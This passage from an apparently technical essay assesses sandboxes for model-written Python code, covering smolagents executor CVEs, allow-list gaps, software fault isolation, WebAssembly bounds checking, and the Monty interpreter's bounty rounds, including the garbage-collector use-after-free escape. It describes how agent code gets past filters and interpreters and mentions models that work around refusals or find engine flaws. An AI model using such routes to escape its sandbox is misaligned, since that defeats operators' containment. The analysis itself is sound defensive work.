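The first row comes from GitLab's *CVE-2025-5120* (2025) and the second from JFrog's *Smolagents Local Python Sandbox Escape* (2025), which advises developers not to use the local executor at all. The third comes from GitLab's *CVE-2026-4963* (2026), which notes that an exploit was public and that the vendor had not answered the reporter. Snyk's *smolagents@1.26.0* lists a code-injection flaw in the executor that affects every version from 1.21.0 onwards, the release that closed the September hole. The routes were not hard to find,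 as huntr's bounty list, *huggingface / smolagents*, includes escape reports from two people, dated 30 July 2025 and both marked as duplicates.

Developers can also weaken the executor by adding modules to the list of allowed imports. Williams (2025), in *Autonomous AI Agents*, examined an example from Hugging Face's own course, for which more than 100,000 people had signed up. The example allowed common data libraries such as pandas and numpy. In his tests, prompts got the model to write code that used those libraries to read and write files on the host, though not every time. A developer who allows pandas for data analysis therefore also gives the code a way to access files. Allowing a network library similarly gives the code a way to send traffic, and GCVE's *CVE-2026-2654* (2026) records that guest code could use one to send requests to the host's internal services.

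Hugging Face has changed its claims for the executor. In an early version of its tutorial, it called the interpreter "designed for security", reported no damage in many uses, and conceded that it was not watertight. The lack of damage is weak evidence, because ordinary users rarely attack their own machines. The reference page for version 1.25.0, *Python code executors*, still called the executor "suitable for running untrusted code", while the README for the same version (Roucher, 2026, *smolagents 1.25.0*) warned that it "must not be used as a security boundary". For version 1.26.0, Hugging Face corrected the reference page, which now tells developers to run untrusted code in a remote executor. It also dropped the WebAssembly executor that JFrog had suggested as an alternative. However, the README's first example creates an agent without choosing an executor, and according to Hugging Face's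 tutorial, agents run code in the user's own environment by default.

### Where the line falls

Defenders of such filters reply that the filters were never meant to stop attackers. Hermetic is a Python package that replaces functions for networking, file access and starting programs with versions that refuse. Its *Threat Model* lists known ways around the package. For example, a library that saved a reference to an original function before Hermetic started can still call it. The document recommends Hermetic for "poorly-behaved-but-not-malicious" plugins and models, such as an agent that decides to install a package nobody asked for. Inside a real sandbox, Hermetic also catches violations earlier than the kernel does and gives clearer error messages.

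A filter is a fair defence against accidents, which cause most of the known harm from agents. It takes little effort to add and stops a careless script at its first forbidden import. It cannot stop a script from doing damage with permissions it was meant to have, such as deleting the wrong file in its own working directory.

Prompt injection and models that overreach make it hard to say which agents count as non-malicious. A model trying to get past a refusal can use the filter's clear error message as a hint about what to work around. Researchers have published many escapes from Python filters, so these are probably in current models' training data. A filter that is adequate for a careless agent may therefore fail if the same agent later tries to bypass it.

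A list of allowed features in a small language is much safer than a list of forbidden features in a large one, but it does not guarantee safety. RestrictedPython allows only a subset of Python's syntax, and smolagents allows only listed modules and operations, yet both have failed repeatedly because the items they allowed gave code access to other features. Allowing `random` also exposed the operating-system module, and allowing ordinary strings exposed a formatting language that could read attributes.

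An allow-list confines guest code only if it is *closed*, meaning that every operation on a permitted object gives another permitted object. CPython's objects do not have this property, because each one leads to its class and from there to objects outside the list. An interpreter with its own objects can have it, since its developers choose what each object exposes. A small language makes closure easier to check, but the interpreter's code must also be free of exploitable bugs. Coghlan (2013), a CPython developer, warned in *The pysandbox project is broken* that even Lua, a much smaller language than Python, is hard to secure inside a process.

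A large programming language can also be safe to run if the sandbox boundary lies below the interpreter. PyPy, an alternative implementation of Python, has a sandbox that intercepts system calls, and Fijalkowski (2013) maintained in *The pysandbox project is broken* that it offered both full Python and security. The post *Running Untrusted Python Code* describes a simpler version that uses seccomp, a Linux feature that restricts a process's system calls. The untrusted code runs in a separate process that can write to two output streams that are already open, but the kernel blocks it from opening files. The code can still get from a number to every class in its process, but this doesn't help it escape because the function it reaches that way still needs a blocked system call.

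When Stinner moved pysandbox's guest code into a separate process, the host and guest could no longer share objects directly. The host had to convert each object the guest needed into data and send it to the guest's process.

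## How compiled isolation confines code

A compiler that confines guest code has to build the protection into the machine code it emits.

### Software fault isolation

The technique is older than WebAssembly. Wahbe, Lucco and colleagues described it in *Efficient Software-Based Fault Isolation* (1993) as a way to run outside developers' extensions within larger programs, such as new data types for the POSTGRES database. The usual protection was to run an extension in its own process, but communication between processes was slow. On one of their test machines, sending a byte to another process and back took about 205 microseconds, compared with a tenth of a microsecond for an ordinary function call. One test query called its extension more than 1.4 million times.

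Their method, *software fault isolation*, keeps the extension in the host's process and confines it through its machine code. Each extension gets one region of addresses for its code and another for its data. All the addresses in a region start with the same bits. Before each store whose address the compiler cannot settle in advance, it inserts two instructions:

```
safe = address with its upper bits cleared
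safe = safe with the region's own upper bits put in
store the value at safe
```

As a decimal example, suppose the data region runs from 7,000,000 to 7,999,999, so that every address in it starts with 7. A stray store to 4,123,456 has its 4 replaced with a 7 and lands at 7,123,456. The store still happens, but it can damage only the extension's own data.

Guest code might jump past the two inserted instructions, straight to the store. The compiler therefore reserves a register, one of the processor's few internal storage slots, to hold the store's address. Only the inserted instructions change this register, so it holds a legal address even after such a jump. The compiler confines jumps in the same way. Guest code can leave its region only through a table of approved exits, which it cannot modify, and trusted code decides whether to carry out its system calls.

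When the host loads the extension, a separate program called a verifier inspects the machine code and rejects it if any store or jump could use an unconfined address, so the compiler does not have to be trusted.

The basic version slowed programs by an average of 4.3% and did not confine loads, so an extension could read everything in the process. That was reasonable for protecting a database from buggy extensions, but a sandbox for model-written code also has to keep the host's access keys secret. When Wahbe and colleagues confined loads as well, the average slowdown rose to 21.8% on one test machine and 17.6% on the other.

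Two members of the team later applied the method to the web. In Lucco, Sharp and Wahbe's *Omniware*, compiled modules ran unchanged on different kinds of machine, and the host controlled what each module could reach. WebAssembly was designed for the same two purposes.

### What WebAssembly lets a program do

Compilers for C, C++, Rust and other languages can translate a program into WebAssembly's bytecode. A *runtime* on the host then usually translates the bytecode into machine code for the local processor. The bytecode has no operation that loads from a host address or jumps to an arbitrary place, so it is much easier to confine than ordinary machine code.

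In WebAssembly's text form, the weather script might look like this:

```
(module
  (import "host" "get_temp"
    (func $get_temp (param f64 f64) (result f64)))
  (func (export "weather") (result f64)
    f64.const 51.5
    f64.const -0.1
    call $get_temp
    f64.const 9
    f64.mul
    f64.const 5
    f64.div
    f64.const 32
    f64.add))
```

The arithmetic uses a stack, as in Monty, but every value has a fixed type. The type `f64` is a 64-bit number that can have a fractional part. Before the program starts, the runtime checks that the stack will hold values of the right types for each operation. Because the types are established in advance, a WebAssembly compiler can turn `f64.mul` into a single machine instruction, whereas Monty's multiply handler has to check its operands each time it runs.

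Strings, lists and other larger data go into *linear memory*, a single array of bytes numbered from zero. The array normally grows in pages of 64 KiB. If a load or store goes past the current end, the program *traps*, meaning it stops with an error and the host regains control.

Much of a running program's state lies outside this array. *Everything Old is New Again* (Lehmann, Kinder and Pradel, 2020) separates the data in linear memory, which the guest controls completely, from the data that the runtime manages, including simple variables, the values on the stack, and return addresses, which record where the program continues when a function ends. Guest code can use a variable by its number but has no access to its address. This separation blocks a classic attack on C programs, in which an attacker writes past the end of a buffer to change a return address and so choose what the processor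 runs next.

WebAssembly also restricts jumps. A branch can only target a block that encloses it in the same function, and the program cannot run bytes from linear memory as code. A C program can choose which function to call at run time by storing the function's address. When compiled to WebAssembly, it stores a position in a table of functions instead. The runtime checks that the table has a function at that position and that its argument and result types match the ones the call declares. If either check fails, the program traps.

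The module can reach outside its sandbox only through *imports*, which are functions that it declares and the host supplies, such as `get_temp` in the example. A module without imports cannot do any input or output, as Chadha, Krueger and colleagues (2023) explain in *Exploring the Use of WebAssembly in HPC*. The host can therefore filter every request, for example by letting a module open files in only one directory. The module can pass numbers directly to an imported function. To pass a string, it places the string in linear memory and passes the string's position, and the host reads it from there.

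### From an index to a host address

A runtime can confine a load by checking its address first. SpiderMonkey's *Is Memory64 actually worth using?* (2025) shows the machine code that Firefox's WebAssembly engine emits for a load checked this way. The check adds four instructions, which fetch the current size of linear memory, compare the address with it, jump to the load if the address is small enough, and otherwise trap.

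On 64-bit machines, runtimes can usually omit this check by relying on virtual memory. The kernel controls which of a process's addresses have real memory behind them. A program can reserve a range of addresses without making it usable, and if an instruction touches that range, the processor stops it and passes control to the kernel. The reservation uses addresses but almost no memory.

A WebAssembly load combines two numbers. The *index* is a value that the program computes as it runs, and the *offset* is a constant written into the instruction. The machine code adds both to the *base*, the host address where linear memory starts:

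```
host address = base + index + offset
```

In an ordinary module, the index and the offset are both unsigned 32-bit integers. Each is less than 4 GiB, so every load starts at the base or less than 8 GiB above it. A runtime can therefore reserve that whole range of addresses, plus a few bytes for loads that start near its end, and make only the linear memory itself usable. The processor then catches every out-of-bounds access, so the compiled code needs no bounds checks.

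Suppose the runtime has placed a module's single page of linear memory at host address 1,000,000,000,000. The module keeps a list of 8-byte temperatures that begins at position 1,024. To read item `i`, the compiled code uses an index of 8 × `i` and an offset of 1,024.

| Item | Index | Offset | Position in linear memory | Host address | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 16 | 1,024 | 1,040 | 1,000,000,001,040 | reads the value |
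| 100,000 | 800,000 | 1,024 | 801,024 | 1,000,000,801,024 | traps |

Linear memory ends at position 65,536, so the load for item 100,000 lands in reserved addresses that have no usable memory. The processor reports a fault, which the runtime turns into a trap. If a hostile module used the largest possible index, 4,294,967,295, the same offset would give position 4,294,968,319, which is slightly more than 4 GiB above the base and still inside the reserved 8 GiB. The host's access keys lie outside this range, so no combination of index and offset reaches them.

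Runtimes can reserve less address space because large offsets are rare in real programs. On 64-bit machines, Wasmtime, a runtime for use outside browsers, by default reserves 4 GiB followed by a 32 MiB *guard region* that never becomes usable. The 4 GiB covers every index, and the guard region covers offsets up to 32 MiB. The compiler adds an explicit check for larger offsets. Firefox uses almost the same layout, with a guard 64 KiB larger. It previously set aside 2 GiB for offsets, which a developer called "unreasonably large" in Mozilla's *Wasm's OffsetGuardLimit and HugeMappedSize can potentially be much smaller*.

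Some settings still require explicit checks. A 32-bit machine doesn't have enough addresses for such reservations, so Wasmtime's default there is only 10 MiB. WebAssembly also allows memories of any size in bytes, but the kernel protects only whole pages, so it cannot mark the exact end of a memory that ends partway through a page.

Even 64-bit machines can run short of addresses. Most use 48-bit addresses, so one process has room for at most 65,536 ranges of 4 GiB. On Wasmtime's issue tracker, fitzgen (2023) warned that reserving these ranges can limit how many modules a system can run at once.

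### Why 64-bit memories need checks

Linear memory with a 32-bit index cannot exceed 4 GiB. WebAssembly 3.0, which Rossberg (2025) announced in September 2025, also allows memories with a 64-bit index. The reservation method fails for these because a 64-bit index can be as large as any host address. In the example above, adding the base and the offset of 1,024 to an index of 2^64 minus 1,000,000,001,024 would give exactly 2^64. The processor keeps only the low 64 bits of the result, so the host address would be 0. A module could choose an index that produces any address in the process.

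No reservation can cover the full range of 64-bit addresses, so runtimes with 64-bit memories check accesses in software (Döllerer and Engelke, 2024). The guard region still lets Wasmtime skip some of these checks. If a program reads at `x+8` and `x+16`, Wasmtime can check `x` once, because both reads then land either in linear memory or in the guard.

The check is also easy to get wrong because adding the offset can overflow. In February 2026, ccarley2 reported in *Fix Memory64 bounds checking and overflow checks in BBQ* that one of the compilers in WebKit, Safari's browser engine, had incorrect bounds checks for 64-bit memories and could overflow on large offsets. The developers have since fixed these errors.

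SpiderMonkey's developers say programs run 10% to more than 100% slower with 64-bit memories, depending on the program. *CAGE* (Fink, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2025) reports a slowdown of about 6% to 8% on processors that can start later instructions before a check has finished, and 52% on a simpler processor that cannot. A script that handles a few megabytes of data gains nothing from a 64-bit memory, and SpiderMonkey's developers recommend it only for programs that need more than 4 GB.

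### The argument in three premises

The case for compiled isolation rests on three premises, which together support the same conclusion as the interpreter's four:

1. The rules for emitted code confine every load, store and jump to the guest's own memory and code, and calls to imports are the only way out.
2. The compiler and the runtime follow these rules without error.
3. The imports grant no more than the host's developer intended.

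A reader can check premise 1 on paper. For loads and stores, the premise depends on the address arithmetic above, or on an explicit check where the arithmetic is not enough. For jumps and calls, it depends on WebAssembly's type rules, and Lehmann and colleagues cite proofs that these rules are sound.

Premise 2, which corresponds to the requirement that an interpreter carry out its operations as specified, covers much more software. An interpreter's developers have to get each handler right, while a compiler's developers have to get the translation right for every program anyone might submit, even when the compiler rearranges the code to make it faster.

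The compiler also relies on the runtime. If the compiler omits a bounds check because it assumes a 32 MiB guard region, the code is safe only if the runtime reserved one. Similarly, when a Wasmtime memory outgrows its reservation, the runtime may copy it to a new base address, and compiled code that still used the old one would access the wrong part of the host's memory. Wasmtime marks the function that passes settings directly to its compiler as unsafe because a wrong setting might break assumptions the sandbox depends on.

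Wahbe and colleagues' verifier checked the compiled machine code, so it could catch the compiler's mistakes. WebAssembly's type check runs on the bytecode before compilation, so it cannot detect errors that the compiler introduces. Fink and colleagues cite a flaw from 2023 in which one wrong translation rule let modules access memory outside their sandbox.

Premise 3 also applies to an interpreter's host functions. In WebAssembly, however, an import often receives a position in linear memory instead of the data. The host function runs outside the sandbox, so it has to check that position itself before reading or writing there.

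### Interpreted WebAssembly

WebAssembly is a format that a runtime can interpret, compile just before the code runs, or compile well in advance, according to Chadha and colleagues. Wasm3, for example, is an interpreter, so the case for it is the four-premise argument. It has no machine-code compiler whose mistakes could open the sandbox.

An operator cannot tell which software has to be correct just from knowing that a product "uses WebAssembly". Even two compiled systems can differ. The runtime Wasmer offers three compilers, which Chadha and colleagues timed on a standard numerical benchmark. The simplest compiled the program in 52 milliseconds. The one based on LLVM, a large collection of compiler software, took 2,811 milliseconds but produced code that ran about four times as fast. Much of the extra speed comes from more elaborate transformations of the code, each of which has to preserve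 the confinement.

### Memory errors inside the module

Compiled isolation protects the host from the module but does little to protect the module from its own bugs. Lehmann and colleagues call the first protection *host security* and use *binary security* for a benign module's resistance to hostile input. They found that WebAssembly often provides less binary security than ordinary machine code.

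Compilers divide linear memory into an area for fixed data such as text constants, a stack for running functions' arrays, and a heap for longer-lived data. In an ordinary program, the kernel can leave unusable gaps between such areas, make constants read-only and place the areas at unpredictable addresses. Linear memory has none of these defences. Every byte up to the current end is readable and writable, and the layout is the same on each run. *Securing Stack Smashing Protection in WebAssembly Applications* (2024) also lists these missing defences.

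One of Lehmann and colleagues' test programs, running in Wasmtime, added a fixed line of text to a fixed file. It also read input into a buffer without checking the input's length. An overlong input overwrote the constants that held the file name and the text, so an attacker could choose which file the program changed and what it wrote. Another test program, on a JavaScript server, chose between two logging functions by their position in the function table. Memory corruption changed the position, so the program instead called a function that runs operating-system commands. The runtime's type check did not stop the call because in WebAssembly the functions each took one 32-bit integer and returned nothing, although their types differed in the original C++ code.

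The runtime worked as specified in both cases. The module used powers the host had given it, in ways its author never intended.

To estimate how many modules are open to such attacks, Lehmann and colleagues analysed 26 modules with 98,924 functions. A third of the functions stored data on the unprotected stack. An attacker who could write to linear memory might be able to redirect an indirect call to 48.1% of the functions. Seventeen of the modules were benchmark programs, and all 26 date from 2020 or earlier, so the figures may not match current software. Fink and colleagues examined eight publicly known memory flaws, including Heartbleed (2014). They concluded that compiling the affected programs to WebAssembly would partly mitigate two of the flaws and not mitigate the other six.

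A hostile program does not need this weakness, since it can already call any of its imports with any arguments. The weakness matters when a trustworthy module handles untrusted data, as an image converter or an interpreter does. The host's developer should then assume that an attacker who finds a bug in the module can use all of its imports.

Researchers and language designers have proposed several ways to reduce such errors:

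- Compilers can add defences that they already use for ordinary machine code. One is a stack canary, a marker value placed after a buffer and checked before the function returns. Lehmann and colleagues recommended this partly because it needs no change to WebAssembly.
- A module can keep its constants in a separate linear memory that none of its store instructions target, which makes them read-only in practice. WebAssembly 3.0 lets one module have several memories. However, each instruction names its memory in advance, so code that handles pointers into different memories has to exist in several versions or copy the data first.
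- *MSWasm* (2022) addresses the fact that C pointers become plain 32-bit integers in WebAssembly, so the runtime cannot tell which object a pointer belongs to. An earlier version of the proposal, which Lehmann and colleagues describe, adds memory regions with a definite size and lifetime, and special values that refer to them. They expected it to slow programs down unless processors provided support.
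- CAGE, Fink and colleagues' system, uses such support in recent Arm processors. The hardware attaches one of 16 tags to each 16-byte block of memory and stores a matching tag in unused bits of the pointer. Access with the wrong tag causes a fault, and freed memory gets a new tag. CAGE slowed programs by less than 5.8%, though with only 16 tags, a stray pointer can sometimes carry the right one by chance.

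### Why Python needs an interpreter inside WebAssembly

If a model writes a script in C or Rust, a compiler can translate it directly to WebAssembly. Python scripts usually take a different route, partly because Python variables have no fixed type. The WebAssembly version above of the weather script's second line, `fahrenheit = celsius * 9 / 5 + 32`, works because `celsius` is always an `f64`. In Python, `celsius` could be a whole number of any size, or an object whose class defines its own multiplication, and it could change as the script runs. A direct compiler would have to emit code that examines the value, finds the right kind of multiplication and calls it, which CPython's multiply handler already does. Python scripts can also use `exec` to run text they have just put together, so the sandbox needs something that can process Python while the script is running.

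WebAssembly 3.0 adds storage that the runtime reclaims automatically when the program no longer needs it, which makes many languages easier to compile directly. Each language's compiler still has to build its own object system. Rossberg lists Java, OCaml, Scala, Kotlin, Scheme and Dart among the languages that use the new storage. Python is not on the list, although Scheme, like Python, determines types while the program runs. Another obstacle is that Python programs expect CPython's large library, parts of which are written in C.

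It is easier to compile the interpreter. CPython is a C program, and Chadha and colleagues describe WebAssembly support for C as mature. Pyodide is built this way. The weather script then runs in these steps:

1. The host copies the script's text into linear memory, where it is ordinary data.
2. CPython, now running as confined machine code, translates the text into Python bytecode and starts its loop.
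3. When the script calls `get_temp`, CPython calls an import, and the host runs the real function and returns the temperature.
4. CPython's handlers do the arithmetic, and the host reads the answer.

The WebAssembly compiler confines CPython but does not restrict what a script can do within it. A script can still start from a number and reach a function that opens files. However, that function has to call an import, so the attempt fails if the host has not supplied one for files. As in an emulator, a memory bug in CPython can damage only the guest's own memory.

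The same reasoning applies to other language engines. Sharma, Gaudet and colleagues (2026) built Mohabi, a version of Firefox that uses software fault isolation to confine the browser's entire JavaScript engine, so that a bug in the engine cannot affect the rest of the browser.

Everything inside the CPython module shares the same linear memory, including the script, CPython's internal records and any data the host has passed in. If two users' scripts run in the same copy of the module, one may be able to read the other's data without escaping the sandbox, so a host that serves several users needs a separate copy for each.

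## Bugs in the interpreter

The third premise of the case for interpreters is that the interpreter carries out its operations as specified. No large program always does, and Pydantic says it would be surprised if Monty had no bugs, though it expects those that remain to be minor. The case for Monty therefore depends on the difference between a minor bug and one that lets guest code reach the host.

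### When a bug becomes an escape

If the developer of the handler for `temps[i]` forgot to check that the position lies inside the list, the guest could read memory outside it. The list holds two temperatures of 8 bytes each and starts at address 5,000, so it ends at 5,016. If the script asked for item 5, a handler written in C would compute 5,000 + 5 × 8 = 5,040 and give the guest whatever eight bytes it found there. If the handler that stores items had the same bug, the guest could change those bytes too.

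In ordinary Rust, the same oversight does much less harm. Rust's standard list type checks the position against the list's length on every access. If the position is too large, the program *panics*, which means it stops in a controlled way. An attacker can make the script fail, and perhaps the process around it, but can't read the memory beyond the list.

The C handler has a *memory error* because it accesses memory outside the object it is working on. Using memory that the program has already released is also a memory error. The Rust handler has only a *logic error*. It does something its developer did not intend, but it accesses only objects that the program may use. Logic errors usually produce a wrong answer or a crash. If Monty's multiply handler rounded badly, the weather script might report 67 degrees instead of 68, but the bug would not expose the host's access keys.

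A memory error is more dangerous because the interpreter keeps its own records in the same memory as the guest's values. A list's record holds its length and the address of its first item. An attacker who can overwrite that record can make a short list appear to cover much of the process's memory, and the handler's check will then approve accesses to the host's data. Other records hold the addresses of machine code that the interpreter is about to run. An attacker who changes one of these addresses may get the processor to run their own code, which is called *remote code execution* when the attacker works from another machine. That code can make system calls itself, with all the authority of the process, so it doesn't need the interpreter to have a handler for opening files.

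A logic error can let the guest escape directly if it is in code that decides what the guest may access, such as a function that checks whether a file path lies inside a permitted directory. A logic error can also cause a memory error elsewhere in the program, which is how an attacker escaped from Monty.

### The first Hack Monty round

On 20 April 2026, *Hack Monty* (Colvin, 2026) offered $5,000 to anyone who could escape from Monty. Colvin wrote that if Pydantic was wrong about how hard that was, it wanted to find out before dropping the "experimental" label. A public server ran any Python code that visitors sent, with Monty as the only barrier. The server held two secrets, one in a file and one in an environment variable. Ordinary Python code can read either in a line or two.

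This experiment was well designed. Participants could study Monty's public source code and try again after each failure, as the usual threat model assumes. Their goal was also unambiguous, because an attacker either knows the secret or does not.

The server received almost 1.5 million requests from about 650 internet addresses, and participants sent 65 reports through the bounty form. The requests averaged roughly 2,300 per address, so programs probably generated most of them. Less than 48 hours after the launch, someone had obtained the secret in the environment variable. Owen Kwan, a researcher at Veria Labs, received the $5,000 for being the first to report how to run his own machine code on the server and read the secret.

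A smaller flaw was outside the interpreter. Guest code that asked for the secret file reached a stand-in supplied by the host. Pydantic explained that somebody wrote text to this stand-in, and other participants read it and believed they had found the secret. Colvin traced the confusion to his own host-side component, whose interface was so poor that he had misused it himself. Pydantic also paid $300 to Stanislav Fort of the security company AISLE, who was the first to identify a weakness in the contest's virtual filesystem. In a real service, a fault that let one user read what another had written would be a serious leak, even if the interpreter's memory stayed intact.

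### How a garbage collector opened the sandbox

Python programs create objects without saying when they have finished with them, so the interpreter has to work out when it can reuse the memory. Monty, like CPython, mainly counts references. Each object has a count of the places that refer to it, and the interpreter releases the object when the count reaches zero. Counting fails when objects refer to each other in a circle:

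```python
a = []
b = [a]
a.append(b)
```

When two lists refer to each other, neither one's reference count reaches zero, even after the script discards both names. Monty therefore also has a *garbage collector*. It starts from a set of *roots*, which are objects known to be in use, follows every reference from them, and releases whatever it has not reached. If the developers leave an object out of the roots and no root leads to it, the collector releases it while the interpreter is still using it.

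Monty's collector had several faults of this kind, including missing roots and errors in following some objects' references. The winning attack used sorting. A Python script can supply its own function for ordering a list, so guest code can run during the sort. The list being sorted was missing from the roots, so if the collector ran at that point, it could free the list, and another object with contents chosen by the guest could take its place. The sort then continued and treated the new object as the list, an error known as a *use after free*.

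In ordinary Rust, the collector's mistake would probably have caused only a crash, because Monty would have panicked on finding a different type of object where it expected a list. It did not panic because this part of Monty relied on a small amount of `unsafe` code, where the programmer, rather than the compiler, must uphold certain guarantees.

The developers used it to get around a restriction in Rust, which at any moment lets either one part of a program change a value or any number of parts read it. The objects in a Python interpreter refer to one another, and under the simplest application of this rule, changing one object would require exclusive access to all of them. Monty could not then add the items of one list to another, because it would have to read one list while changing the other. Rust's library includes types that apply the rule to each object separately and check it as the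 program runs, but the developers decided that these would make Monty slower and its code more complicated.

The developers wrote their own mechanism instead. It relied on Python objects in Monty never changing type after creation, and on Monty running only one thread, or sequence of instructions, at a time. The developers documented what the unsafe code required and tested it with Miri, an interpreter for Rust programs that detects many illegal uses of memory. They did not foresee that a faulty garbage collector could violate those requirements by replacing one object with another of a different type.

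David Hewitt, who wrote Pydantic's 7 May postmortem, argues that the case still supports Rust, because developers can focus their review on the few sections marked unsafe. This is only partly convincing, because the damage happened in those sections but the mistake that triggered it was in the collector. Someone who read only the unsafe sections and accepted their documented requirements could easily have missed the mistake. Monty's trusted computing base for memory safety therefore includes the unsafe sections and any ordinary code that can break their requirements.

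Pydantic fixed the flaw in version 0.0.16 by adding every object the unsafe code depended on to the roots. It also reviewed the unsafe sections again and said it was confident that no memory-safety problems remained. However, it acknowledged that the collector's design still allows missing roots, so developers who add a feature like sorting have to remember to protect the objects it uses. Pydantic hoped to solve this before the next round. When it announced that round, it listed the fix, the review and a stronger filesystem, but no new collector design.

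### Two more rounds

Pydantic doubled the prize to $10,000 for round 2, with funding from Hugging Face and Prefect. Prefect's FastMCP software uses Monty by default to run scripts written by models, and the company called the bounty the cheapest way to get serious researchers to test Monty.

Round 2 of Hack Monty began at the end of May. According to Pydantic's *Hack Monty Round 3 & Round 2 results*, nobody escaped or read either secret, but participants reported crashes, problems with resource limits and differences from CPython. Monty therefore still departed from its specification, though Pydantic says none of these departures crossed the sandbox boundary.

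Round 3 ran in August with a prize of up to $20,000. Participants connected to a remote service that ran each session in its own worker process. Pydantic now also offered money for crashing the server that ran the workers, and for reaching anything outside a directory that the host had shared with the guest. According to Pydantic's contest page, *Hack Monty*, each session had at most 10 MiB of memory and five seconds of running time. An attack that needed more of either would have failed there, but it might work where an operator sets looser limits.

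Pydantic does not appear to have published a result for round 3. Its *Agent Sandboxes*, which describes its hosted service, mentions only that the last announced round ran through August. Pydantic had planned to release a stable version 1 after the contest, and by 24 November it had released version 1.7.0 of Monty and marked the package as ready for production (Pydantic, 2026). That reflects the company's confidence in Monty but does not show whether anyone escaped in August.

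### What a bounty without a winner can show

Kwan's report proved that guest code could escape from the version of Monty then on the server. Everyone failed in round 2, but that proves much less, because the result depends on who tried, how hard they tried and what they tried. Pydantic's summary doesn't give the number of participants or requests for that round. If far fewer people took part than in round 1, it would be unsurprising for them to miss even a serious flaw.

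A large number of requests would not show that the interpreter is secure either. In the postmortem, Pydantic described the first round's traffic as more than a million attacks, only one of which escaped. Many of those requests may have been variations on the same idea, or simple tests that the server was working. An escape like Kwan's requires an unusual combination of events, and a million scripts that never trigger the collector during a sort would not find it. Pydantic was more careful when it announced round 2, conceding that 1.5 million requests did not cover everything an attacker could try.

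Criminals who wanted to use a flaw against companies that run Monty also had good reason to avoid the contest. In the first two rounds, Pydantic made its records of the server's activity public, so anyone who tried an escape there risked revealing it. Round 2 paid nothing for crashes, even though a crash can be the first visible sign of a memory error. A participant who found one had to turn it into a full escape, or into some other access to the host, to win a prize.

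The results also apply only to the code that was on the server at the time. In August, Pydantic reported that Monty's compatibility with CPython had improved massively since May, which means much of the interpreter was new or changed. Pydantic now runs a continuous bounty programme, which suits changing code better than a time-limited contest.

Participants in Round 2 could read a detailed explanation of the earlier flaw and look for others like it, and they could win twice as much money. Their failure makes it less likely that Monty then contained an escape that a skilled person could find quickly. It is weak evidence of what a well-funded team could find in several months, or what a model could find by searching continuously.

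### Browser engines without their compilers

Web browsers have a longer record and have faced more determined attackers. A JavaScript engine usually starts a script in an interpreter, then uses a *just-in-time compiler* to turn the parts that run often into machine code while the program runs. This compiler is a frequent source of security flaws, so some vendors let users switch it off. Apple's Lockdown Mode, introduced in 2022, does this in Safari, and Microsoft's Enhanced Security Mode does it in Edge. Without the compiler, the engine relies on interpreters, so the attacks that still work give some idea of how often the third premise fails in practice.

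Sharma and colleagues report that 5 of the 12 exploits in 2025 against V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine, would have worked without the just-in-time compiler. They took the count from Google's V8 tracker in November, so it may omit the end of the year. Twelve cases are too few for a reliable percentage. Some of the five flaws may have been outside the interpreter, because an engine without its compiler still has a garbage collector and a large library of built-in functions, and a flaw in either can be enough for an exploit.

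Switching off the compiler would therefore have stopped seven of the twelve exploits but left users exposed to the other five. Switching it off also makes scripts slower. In Firefox's engine, the compilers speed up JavaScript by a factor of 3.5 to 7.

Sharma and colleagues also cite 23 remote-code-execution flaws in the interpreter that Edge uses in its enhanced security mode. The count is Wang and Chen's own. In the abstract of their conference talk, *Enhanced Insecurity Mode*, they say they found and reported the flaws over a year of work. The flaws were in DrumBrake, the interpreter that runs WebAssembly when the compiler is off, so the count does not cover Edge's JavaScript interpreter.

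WebAssembly's simple instructions did not make the DrumBrake interpreter safe. Wang and Chen found several classes of flaw in it, including type confusion, in which the interpreter treats a value of one type as another. Part of the explanation may be that WebAssembly has grown. Its newer versions include objects that the runtime manages, and an interpreter has to track their types. Microsoft had also presented the mode as protection on unfamiliar websites, which made its interpreter an attractive target.

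Attackers can also still exploit interpreter flaws after the original developers have fixed them. *Patch Gap to Mobile Renderer RCE* (2026) describes the security company OtterSec's attack on Samsung's browser on the Galaxy S25 phone. The browser contained a six-month-old copy of V8, and OtterSec used a known flaw in V8's bytecode interpreter to run code in the process that displays web pages. From there it could also run scripts as if they belonged to other websites. Any application that includes an interpreter as a library has the same problem, because its users are protected only after its developers adopt the fixed version.

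These cases can't be used to estimate a failure rate for Monty. V8 is written in C++, where a missing bounds check can directly become a memory error, while most of Monty is in safe Rust. Sharma and colleagues point out that a language like Rust cannot prevent errors in machine code that an engine generates as it runs. An interpreter such as Monty generates none, so it has an advantage over both V8 and a compiled sandbox: Rust's checks cover nearly all the code that the processor runs on the guest's behalf.

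On the other hand, skilled attackers have studied V8 for many years, while Monty has been public for less than one, which partly explains Monty's shorter list of known escapes. Sharma and colleagues discuss flaws in JavaScript engines that Anthropic's Mythos model reported, so designers of a sandbox for model-written code should assume that a capable guest could find such flaws too.

### Emulation and QEMU's policy

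QEMU, a widely used program that simulates whole computers, can run a guest system in two ways. With hardware virtualisation, the processor runs the guest's instructions itself, under restrictions built into the hardware. In emulation mode, QEMU carries out the instructions in software, so the guest can be built for a different type of processor.

QEMU's developers have long treated virtualisation and emulation differently in their security documentation. They accept escapes from virtualised guests as security bugs, but they tell users not to rely on emulation for isolation and do not class bugs that affect only emulation as security bugs. They explain that much of the emulation code was historically written without hostile guests in mind, though they say it should in principle meet the same standard.

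This policy does not show that emulation cannot confine a program. QEMU's emulation mode differs from a simple interpreter because it translates the guest's instructions into machine code for speed, so it shares some of the risks of a compiler. It also has to simulate disks, network cards and displays, all of which handle data from the guest.

An escape described by Calif, a security research company, shows the danger of that extra software. The attack lets code in a QEMU guest run arbitrary code on the host, but only if QEMU's VNC server is on. The server lets a person see and control the guest's screen remotely, and Calif notes that most systems without a monitor enable it by default. On UTM, a Mac application built on QEMU, the user must also have chosen emulation instead of the default virtualisation. A guest that only has to compute a temperature needs no screen, so its emulator could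 leave out the VNC server, which would block this attack.

QEMU's policy matters most after somebody finds a flaw. Pydantic asks people to report escapes from Monty privately and pays for the reports, because it presents the interpreter itself as the security boundary (Pydantic offers no container or system-call filter beneath the interpreter). QEMU's developers make no such commitment to operators who use its emulation mode as a sandbox, and may handle an escape as an ordinary bug, in public and without urgency.

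## Bugs in the compiler and its runtime

The case for compiled isolation assumes that the compiler and runtime follow their rules correctly. Wasmtime is a good test of this assumption because its developers publish its flaws in detail and researchers have tried to prove part of its compiler correct.

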